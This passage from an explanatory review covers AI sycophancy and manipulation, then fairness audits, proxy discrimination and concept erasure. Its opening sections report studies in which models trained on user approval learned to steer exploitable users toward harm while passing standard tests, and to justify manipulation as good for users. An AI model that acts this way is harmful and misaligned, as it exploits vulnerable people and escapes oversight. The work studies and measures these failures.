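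Standard tests did not reveal the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. Quiz questions don't identify the user as someone who would reward harmful encouragement, so they never triggered the behavior.

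Adding safety data made this worse because it improved the test scores without making therapy conversations safer. A judge model could recognize the most obvious harm in conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has those conversations, and the judge often missed subtler steering.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, with a prompt that pressed it hard to examine its motives. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

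### From simulated users to real approval

The main weakness of this evidence is that the user feedback was simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made exploitable users reward bad replies, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. Their models were small, though the same behavior emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They did not train on real people because doing so would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that a few exploitable users are enough to produce the behavior. The 2% result makes this plausible, but it does not show how many real people give feedback like this.

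Companies do train on approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten updates to a deployed system, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions. The paper recommends combining this model with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

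OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a similar signal, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, as a reward, alongside other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

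As in the simulations, nobody intended this result and the usual tests missed it. But the change was broad enough for OpenAI to notice within days, and the company did not report that vulnerable users received worse replies than other users. A model that misbehaved with only 2% of its users would be much harder to catch from overall ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

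In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. Ratings may therefore fail to reveal harm when users do not realize they have been misled. The findings about vulnerability and approval come from different samples, so they do not establish that vulnerable users were the ones who approved. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies.

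A reward based on more than approval may create less pressure toward harmful influence. The same researchers tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate replies to prompts designed to invite harmful influence. This did not change the rate of such influence much. The preference model did not favor harmful replies the way users' ratings seemed to, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

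*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people prefer agreement less strongly than many accounts of sycophancy assume. In one of three large collections of choices between chatbot replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But for mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, and −2.3 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. Whether feedback rewards inappropriate validation therefore depends heavily on who gives the feedback and what they are judging.

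Automated graders can introduce the same incentive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules favoring the opposite values. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they expected this effect, and 20 values picked at random had mixed results.

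### User profiles and sycophancy

Personal information can also change a model's behavior without further training. Many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later conversations, much as the profiles in the therapy experiments supplied a user's traits.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked several models for advice about ten personal conflicts in which an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

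Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate of sycophancy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. These increases may have occurred without the models inferring anything about the students, since unrelated conversations with no personal details also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. How accurately a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on its sycophancy.

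Political explanations gave clearer evidence of inference. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's past conversations. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations did not improve the match on average, but explanations matched better when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics than when it had inferred nothing, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Most of the students' questions had little to do with politics, yet 71% of the students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their views as at least somewhat accurate.

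Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages from invented people. Each message contained a claim that the model might or might not have good reason to accept. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the person raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. To separate the effect of personal information from that of extra text, they also gave models another person's profile, which made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement.

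The content of the matching profile therefore matters, at least with invented users. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from people who seemed open to it. Widely used models thus already adjust how readily they correct someone based on what they can tell about that person, and training on approval could strengthen this tendency where it increases reward. The result doesn't show that the models were exploiting a vulnerability to gain reward, since nobody trained them on these people's approval.

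Stored memories can have this effect even when a question gives no hint of what the user wants to hear. In *PersistBench* (2026), models often repeated false or extreme opinions from memories when answering neutral questions. Summarizing a user's chats to make a chatbot more helpful can strengthen the effect. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models given memories extracted from the chat history showed 2.4 times as much sycophancy on scientific questions, and 1.6 times as much on moral ones, as models given the original history.

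## Removing features and auditing the ones that remain

The simplest way to keep a system from acting on a sensitive fact is to delete the field that records it, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, concludes that deletion reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient, because features that correlate with the deleted one can take its place. The app behind the late-night offer never recorded who was depressed, so it has no such field to delete. Any protection has to come from finding the proxies and removing or altering them.

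### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

The best field evidence on removing features comes from Facebook. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people and reach other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. Under the 2019 settlement, Facebook introduced a separate tool, Special Ad Audiences, for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The new tool did not use users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code or "interested in" field.

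Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They used public voter records, which give each voter's gender and age, to build lists of 10,000 people with a known makeup, such as all women or 20% men. They gave each list to both tools and asked for the smallest audience available, 1% of the US population. They then measured the gender and age makeup of both audiences by running the same ad for Google's search page to each and recording who saw it. Because both tools started from the same list, a difference between their audiences should reflect the deleted fields.

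Because Facebook does not report viewers' race or politics, the researchers instead estimated what share of a much larger list of North Carolina voters each audience contained.

| List given to both tools | Measure | Ordinary tool | Fields deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women among people who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men only | Men among people who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
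| Black voters only | Share of Black voters in the audience; share of white voters | 61%; 16% | 62%; 12% |
| Democrats only | Share of Democrats in the audience; share of Republicans | 52%; 32% | 42%; 26% |

Deleting gender and the related fields reduced the share of women by about five percentage points. The tool that ignored zip codes was about five times as likely to include a Black voter as a white one, compared with about four times for the ordinary tool. The researchers call their results on race suggestive, because most members of each audience were not on the voter lists.

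The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its existing staff, using Facebook employees' email addresses. The audience for the job ad they ran with Special Ad Audiences was 88% men, compared with 54% when they started from random phone numbers. The tool would not have worked for an employer who relied on it to avoid discrimination, although the researchers do not think Facebook built it incorrectly.

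Part of the skew in who saw the ads came from Facebook's delivery software, which chooses which members of an audience see each ad. When the researchers advertised different jobs to the same audience, 72% of the people who saw the supermarket job ad were women, and 66% of those who saw the artificial intelligence job ad were men. The delivery software affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between tools, since both sets of ads went through it.

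The audit concerned demographics, not mental health. Gender probably leaves a stronger trace in online behavior than depression does, so deleting features might leave less information behind in the shopping app. But as in the audit, a shop that uploaded a list of customers who had bought after late-night offers would get more people like them, including people who shared their depression.

### Testing features and combinations

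An audit of the remaining features can build on the distinction between a feature's capacity to reveal an attribute and a model's use of that capacity, which Tschantz and Weerts and colleagues draw. Starting with a sample of users whose condition the auditor knows, the procedure has five steps:

1. Test how well each feature predicts the vulnerability.
2. Test combinations of features in the same way.
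3. Check whether the predictive features also influence decisions.
4. Remove or alter the ones that do.
5. Retrain the system and repeat the tests.

An average measure of association can miss a feature that reveals a great deal about a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, created artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to a protected group and 1% had a rare trait. Even when 92% of the people with the trait belonged to the group, the trait's AUC for predicting membership was only 0.51. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, therefore looks for the range of a feature's values in which group members are most concentrated. The feature counts as a proxy if their share in that range reaches

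*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π),

where π is the group's share of the population and *B* is the number of times the feature must multiply the odds of membership.

If one user in ten is depressed, *B* = 3 sets the threshold at a 25% chance of depression, which is also the point at which the late-night offer becomes profitable. Night-time activity would fail the test, because 31% of users active after 2 a.m. are depressed. With *B* = 19, the value Sharma uses for artificial data, the threshold would be 68% and night-time activity would pass, even though the app makes 45 from it. Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the organization running the test. For an optimizer, payoffs are a better basis for that choice than convention, because they determine how much evidence is enough to change a decision.

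The five independent signals would all pass even at *B* = 3, since each one alone only doubles the odds and raises the chance of depression to 18%. The app profits by combining them, so an auditor has to test combinations too. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a hundred features form about 75 million sets of five. An easier method is to train a model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the features at once. In the example, each signal alone has an AUC of 0.60, and the five together have an AUC of 0.75.

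Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used this method on data sets common in fairness research. In Adult, which contains census data on about 48,000 Americans, the other features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93 and marital status with an AUC of 0.99. In Folktables, another census data set, the other features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68. The amount of information that remains about a deleted attribute therefore varies greatly with the attribute and the data.

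Tschantz warns that auditors can measure association in so many ways that they could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy. They therefore need to concentrate on the strongest proxies or on those the model uses. Weerts and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating a passed test as proof that a model is free of proxy discrimination.

### Testing whether the system uses a proxy

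Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine association and influence in one definition. They divide a model into an intermediate calculation and the rest of the program. The model uses a proxy if the result of that calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final decision. If *X* is the intermediate result and *Z* the attribute, the association is

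*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*).

Here *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The association is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, the auditor replaces one person's intermediate result with a randomly chosen person's and calculates how often the decision changes. A human reviewer then judges whether using the proxy is acceptable. For example, one of the researchers' models used short study time as a proxy for alcohol consumption when predicting students' grades. The researchers considered this legitimate because study time is plainly relevant to grades.

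For the app's rule of showing the offer after 2 a.m., the association is 0.06 and the influence is 0.31. The association is low because most people who are awake at that hour are not depressed. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, a companion paper by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), describes a proxy that scored 0.1 on both measures as relatively strong. An auditor who set both thresholds at 0.1 would miss the night-time rule, so these thresholds also need to reflect what the optimizer can earn.

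Inspecting a model can reveal proxy use that does not show in its decisions. Datta and colleagues imagine a retailer that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. It also sends the ads to customers who are not pregnant but rarely look at ads, so that receiving one no longer correlates with pregnancy. Comparing the ads sent to pregnant and non-pregnant customers would show no difference, but inspecting the program would reveal the calculation that identifies pregnant customers. The shopping app could hide its targeting at no cost by also sending the offer to healthy users who never open their notifications.

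The companion paper also shows why an auditor must test again after retraining. Datta and colleagues left marital status out of the Adult data and trained a model to predict income. The model used relationship status, essentially a more detailed version of marital status, as a proxy. When they removed that feature and retrained, the new model combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy for marital status. Deleting all three could have made the model less accurate, so they instead used a repair algorithm that replaces a small part of the trained model with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. This brought the new proxy below their thresholds and left most of the model unchanged.

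The method requires access to the model's code and an operator who is not trying to evade the audit. It works on models such as decision trees and linear formulas but not on large neural networks. It can also miss weak proxies that are scattered through a program and are influential only in combination. This is a serious gap when an app's reward depends on several weak signals.

### Indirect influence and attribution

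Auditors who can run a model but not inspect it can use the method in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016). They alter the data so that the other features no longer reveal the attribute, then run the unchanged model on it. Any loss of accuracy measures how much the model relied on the attribute, directly or through proxies.

One method changes each feature as little as possible while giving two groups of users the same distribution of values. Suppose an app records minutes of phone use after 2 a.m. A depressed user who ranks above 70% of depressed users has 60 minutes, and a user who ranks above 70% of those who are not depressed has 20. The method changes both values to 40. It does this at every rank, so each user keeps their position within their own group.

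Because the method treats features separately, it can leave information in their combinations. Suppose half of depressed users and half of other users stay up late, and half of each group have stopped commuting. Depressed users do both or neither, while everyone else does exactly one. Neither feature alone distinguishes the groups, so the method would not alter them, but together they identify every depressed user. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working feature by feature cannot guarantee the removal of all influence. Their audit also requires the sensitive attribute itself, so an auditor would have to add a depression column to the app's data.

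Attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, are easier to apply because they need only the model and its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the average change in a prediction when a feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

Correlated features make these scores hard to interpret. If ten records contain identical information and the model relies on them equally, each receives a tenth of the credit, and all of them may look unimportant. If the model instead relies entirely on one record, SHAP can give the other nine no credit, although a retrained model could use any of them in its place.

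An experiment by Adler and colleagues shows a similar problem with an older method that scrambles features to measure their direct influence. They created three columns that carried the same information about the correct answer. A decision tree used only one of them, so the older method measured no influence for the other two. A second type of model used all three, and scrambling any one column left about 87% of its predictions unchanged, so no column looked essential. When the researchers used their own method to remove the shared information from all the columns, the model's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

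Attributions can also mislead because software often calculates the effect of leaving out a feature by substituting values from other users. This can produce impossible combinations, such as someone who sent messages at 3 a.m. from a phone that was off all night, so that the scores partly reflect how the model responds to people who could not exist.

Even an accurate score does not show why a feature matters. A high score for night-time activity shows that it affects the decision, but not whether it predicts reward because it indicates depression or because it indicates night-shift work. Strümke and colleagues propose having a psychology expert check the important features for links to a vulnerability. That could work for night-time activity, but probably not for a feature like favorite color in the chatbot experiments.

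### Deleting one of five signals

Suppose an audit of the shopping app finds that activity after 2 a.m. is a proxy, and the company deletes that field. If the app still stores the time of each message, it can reconstruct the deleted field exactly. After retraining, it would show the offer to the same people and make the same profit.

Deleting signals has more effect when they are independent, but it still does not stop the targeting. The table below starts with the five signals that each appear in 40% of depressed users and 20% of others. After each deletion, the app retrains and finds the most profitable rule for 1,000 users.

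| Signals left | AUC for depression | Signals needed for an offer | Users shown the offer | Depressed users among them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 3 | 84 | 32 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 3 | 42 | 18 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2 | 52 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.60 | No offers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one of the five signals is deleted, the app still shows the offer to anyone with at least three. It targets fewer people, but 42% of them are depressed, compared with 38% before. When the number of available signals falls from three to two, the app loses nothing, and the number of depressed users it targets rises from 6 to 16. The offers stop only when a single signal remains, because users with that signal have at most a 25% chance of being depressed. An app with hundreds of behavioral records would have to lose many more before the offers stopped.

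The last row also shows that an audit need not remove every trace of the vulnerability. The remaining signal still predicts depression, but too weakly to make an offer profitable. How much must be deleted therefore depends on the payoffs.

### How much remains after removal

Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature most strongly correlated with the protected attribute and trained a new model to predict the attribute, stopping when the model did no better than guessing. Deleting enough features can therefore remove the information those models could detect, although a stronger model might still find some.

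They also introduced deliberate errors into the training data to see when proxies do the most harm. In Adult, they relabeled every high-earning woman as a low earner. The gap between men and women in the trained model's success at identifying high earners then rose from 8 percentage points to 55. A similar change in Folktables, where proxies for race are weaker, raised the gap between ethnic groups from 5 points to 9, an increase that was not statistically significant. In Adult, the effect of mislabeling also shrank as they removed proxies. So strong proxies matter most when the training target depends on the protected attribute. The reward from the late-night offer is an extreme case, because depression determines whether the app gains or loses.

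*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that disparity remained after an audit neutralized only the explicit proxies. The paper measures disparity with the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favorable decisions divided by a better-treated group's rate. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. In the Adult data set, correcting every decision that the audit flagged raised the ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. In COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, it rose from 0.645 to 0.703.

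The paper attributes the remaining gap to features it had classified as merit, such as education and hours worked, which also correlate with sex and race. That correlation doesn't prove the system used those features as proxies, because longer hours can raise income regardless of sex. The result of an audit therefore depends on where people draw the line between a proxy and a legitimate reason.

Deletion also discards legitimate information, so Sharma proposes adjusting proxies instead. The method adds a correction to each person's proxy value, computed from their other features, so that group members are less concentrated in any range of the adjusted feature. In Californian census data, Sharma's test flagged education as a proxy for belonging to the racial category "some other race". Removing education lowered the AUC of a model that predicted income from 0.896 to 0.887. With a small neural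 network and three strengths of adjustment, the adjusted feature kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. The highest concentration of group members fell from 29% to between 14% and 24%, while the group made up about 12% of the whole population.

However, the model still receives the features that determine the correction. A flexible model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value, so the adjustment removes no information from the data as a whole. Sharma aims only to keep a single feature from carrying information beyond what the rest of the data already reveals. That may satisfy a rule about individual features, but optimizing for reward would favor undoing the correction whenever the original value increased reward.

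These studies show that leakage can persist after an apparently sensible correction. None of them measured proxies for depression, so their results can't be used to determine how many features a shopping app would have to delete.

### The four audit questions

Strümke and colleagues propose four questions for an auditor who suspects a model of exploiting a particular vulnerability:

- Do its training data contain enough information to infer the vulnerability?
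- Does it systematically treat vulnerable people differently?
- Has it formed an internal representation of the vulnerability?
- Does it give high importance to features associated with the vulnerability?

An auditor can check the training data for signs of known symptoms, such as disturbed sleep. To examine internal representations, the auditor tests whether a neural network's internal values separate vulnerable people from others. Measuring feature importance requires an attribution method such as SHAP, which has the weaknesses described above.

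The question about treatment is the most direct, because an auditor can answer it by comparing decisions. The app's night-time rule gives the offer to 60% of depressed users and 15% of others. If the auditor does not know who is depressed, Strümke and colleagues suggest training a separate model, C, to detect the vulnerability. The auditor then checks whether the suspect model tends to select the people C flags. The two models can use different features. Overlap is a reason to investigate further but does not establish exploitation, since a system that offered depressed users a helpline would also select the people C flags.

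### The need for sensitive labels

All these tests depend on knowing whether at least some people are vulnerable. To build C, someone has to collect mental health diagnoses or questionnaire results, which nobody should gather lightly. Strümke and colleagues consider labeled data sets of vulnerable people too risky to create, even for an audit, and they reject having platforms ask all their users about their mental health. Yet they argue that models that detect vulnerabilities accidentally or covertly pose a greater risk of abuse than a model like C, built openly to catch such models. They leave open who should build and hold C, and whether it would count as sensitive data.

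Datta and colleagues are more willing to let auditors infer sensitive attributes. In their view, privacy depends on the purpose of an inference as well as its content, and detecting misuse is a justified purpose. They compare this to a search engine inferring that a user is at risk of suicide to show prevention information. This is a good argument for permitting the inference, but the resulting records could still leak or be used for something else later.

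Strümke and colleagues suggest generating synthetic data from psychological descriptions of vulnerabilities. An auditor could invent users with typical symptoms of depression and check whether they receive more offers than otherwise similar users. This would not expose any real person's illness, and it could catch a system that responds to familiar signs such as poor sleep. But invented users have only the signals their designers give them, so synthetic data are better for confirming a suspected proxy than for finding an unknown one. If the app had learned to target people who stopped commuting, and the designers had not thought of commuting, the audit would miss this.

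Estimated labels have a different weakness. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be independent of an estimated attribute and still depend on the true one. Suppose the app's auditor has only the night-time record and labels each user with their more likely condition. Even users active after 2 a.m. have only a 31% chance of depression, so the auditor would label everyone "not depressed". The audit would then have no depressed group to compare with the rest and would miss a rule that gives the offer to depressed users four times as often.

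A better estimator helps, but its errors still make the difference look smaller than it is. Suppose C is as accurate as Tieleman and colleagues' chatbot-based system, and its errors are unrelated to night-time activity. Among the app's 1,000 users, it would flag 92 correctly and 324 incorrectly. The night-time rule would give the offer to 25% of the flagged users and 16% of the rest, so the true fourfold difference would look like a ratio of only 1.6. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold for calling something a proxy to allow for this dilution. If C also relied on night-time activity, its errors would coincide with the app's, and the audit could exaggerate the difference.

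A small group of volunteers would avoid some of these problems, because an audit needs far fewer labels than training does. If 100 depressed users and 100 others completed a questionnaire, a difference of 60% versus 15% between the groups would be about seven times what chance would typically produce. Hundreds of people provided such information along with their data in Sehgal and colleagues' study of donated ChatGPT histories. But volunteers may differ from the users most at risk, and their labels would soon go out of date.

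## Erasing a vulnerability from a model's internal representations

The app's developers could keep the records and instead remove the depression signal inside the model. A neural network turns each user's data into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its decision from that vector. Concept erasure alters the vector so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from it, while keeping as much other information as possible. An auditor then doesn't have to list the suspicious combinations of records, because any combination can affect the decision only through the vector.

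Perfect erasure would stop the targeting. Suppose the app bases its decisions only on an erased vector *Z* that is statistically independent of depression. The chance of depression is then 10% for every value of *Z*, so an offer loses 0.6 on average whoever receives it, and further training would not reveal a group worth targeting. The app also could not identify depressed users to direct them to a helpline. It could still gain by making people ill, because that requires no information about individuals.

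Real methods only approximate this independence, and they need labels for at least some users' depression to do it.

### What probes can show

Researchers look for an attribute in a vector with a probe, a small model that they train to predict the attribute from the vector alone. In the terms of Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, an attribute has "leaked" if a probe can predict it better than chance, and is "guarded" if no probe can. They trained networks to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, on data in which the sentiment had no correlation with the author's race. A probe could still predict race from the network's vectors with 64.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on location and wording.)

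A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers erase the information and measure how the network's output changes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Erasing them did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read them best from earlier layers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what matters for a decision. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, because a different probe might succeed.

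### Adversarial training

An early approach was to train the network against a probe. The network has an encoder *h*, which produces the vector, and a classifier *c*, which performs the task. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute *z* from the same vector. The adversary minimizes its own error, while the encoder and classifier minimize

*L*(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − *L*(adv(*h*(*x*)), *z*),

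where *L* measures error and *y* is the correct answer to the task. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail.

This seemed to work in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on the same data, using the same design as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
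|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment; race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%; 64.7% |
| Mentions of other users; race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%; 81.5% |
| Mentions of other users; gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%; 75.6% |
| Mentions of other users; age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%; 72.5% |

After adversarial training, a new probe could still recover most of the gender and age information that was recoverable without it. This is probably because the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary at each step, whereas the new probe trains on a fixed encoder. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once each removed more of the information, but none removed all of it. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should rely on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

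An optimizer can profit from a pattern that predicts depression only a few percentage points better than chance. Suppose a leftover pattern in the vector singles out 20 of the app's 1,000 users, and 10 of those 20 are depressed. On a test set with equal numbers of depressed and other users, a probe using this pattern would be right just 54% of the time, but offers to those 20 users would still earn 30 and lose 10.

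### Linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues' method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), relies on a proof rather than on training networks against each other. It protects against linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They prove that no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same prediction if and only if the average vector is the same for every group.

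One direction of the proof assumes that the groups have the same average vector. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for that group's average vector, so every group has the same average score. If the error measure is convex, as the usual ones for training probes are, replacing every individual score with that average cannot increase the expected error. A constant prediction is therefore at least as good as the probe.

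To make the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, LEACE replaces each vector *x* with

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average vector. *W* rescales the data so that its components are uncorrelated and vary equally, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute like depression, this removes just one direction. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the formula.

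Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short online biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from these vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

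### Two signals that agree

Linear erasure can miss an attribute completely. In the earlier case, depressed users either stay up late and have stopped commuting, or do neither, while everyone else does exactly one of these. Let *s* be 1 for users who stay up late and −1 for the rest, and let *t* be 1 for users who have stopped commuting and −1 for the rest.

| *s* | *t* | *s* × *t* | Depressed users | Other users |
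|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 450 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 450 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

Both groups average 0 on both signals. A linear probe trained in the usual way would therefore give everyone a 10% chance of depression, and LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. But the product *s* × *t* is 1 for every depressed user and −1 for everyone else. A small neural network can learn that product, and an app that used it would earn 300, as much as if it had a list of depressed users.

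The app could profit even without the product. The proof covers probes that minimize a convex error, but not decisions with a cutoff. If the app adds the two signals and shows the offer only when the total is 2, it reaches 50 depressed users and nobody else, and earns 150. Training on reward can produce such a cutoff even after an auditor's linear probe has detected nothing.

### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

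Protection against every possible probe requires the vector to be independent of the attribute, and independence has a minimum price. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), if *X* is the original vector, *A* the attribute and *Z* the erased vector, then perfect erasure implies

*I*(*Z*; *X*) ≤ *H*(*X*|*A*).

The erased vector can keep at most the information in the original that remains uncertain once the attribute is known.

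In the two-signal example, *X* contains 1.47 bits of information. Once we know whether a user is depressed, two equally likely combinations remain, so *H*(*X*|*A*) is 1 bit. Keeping the night-time signal and discarding the commute reaches this limit. Half of depressed users and half of other users stay up late, so the night-time signal reveals nothing about depression. Keeping more than 1 bit would leak information about depression, at least as much as the amount over 1 bit.

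The example satisfies the paper's assumptions, including that no combination occurs in both groups, which is rarely true of real data. Reaching the limit also requires the groups' distributions to have the same shape, as they do here. In tests on real text, the method had to estimate these distributions from samples. It left less information about religion in vectors for online comments than the methods it was compared with, but it did not achieve the perfect erasure described in the theory.

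Several methods try to approach independence without such strict conditions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which chooses dimensions of the vector to discard so that the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. In the two-signal example, it would have to drop one signal entirely. They tested it on the same kind of BERT-encoded biographies. In one version, they first applied a form of LEACE, which removes what linear probes can detect, and then used LEOPARD to reduce the vector from 768 dimensions to 150. A neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% available from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEOPARD did worse on race in tweets, which seems to be encoded less linearly, and removing it took many more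 dimensions.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that reduces a measure of dependence called HSIC in small steps. HSIC measures how strongly smooth functions of the vector correlate with functions of the attribute, as *s* × *t* does with depression. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. Working in small steps lets the researchers track how much less useful the vector becomes at each one. Nonlinear probes were close to chance after Obliviator, but still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points after the best earlier methods the researchers tested.

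Erasing race harmed sentiment prediction more when one dialect group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones than when the data was balanced. After erasure, vectors from newer language models kept more of their usefulness than BERT's, apparently because those models separate gender from profession better.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines an HSIC penalty with a reconstruction test. An encoder produces the erased vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the erased vector and the attribute's true value. The paper proves that if the decoder succeeds perfectly and the erased vector is independent of the attribute, then only the attribute has been lost. It does not show that training will reach this ideal outcome.

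The results on BERT's biography vectors can be compared roughly, although the teams used different probes. The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Guarantee | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | No linear probe beats a constant prediction | Chance, for linear probes | 77.3% |
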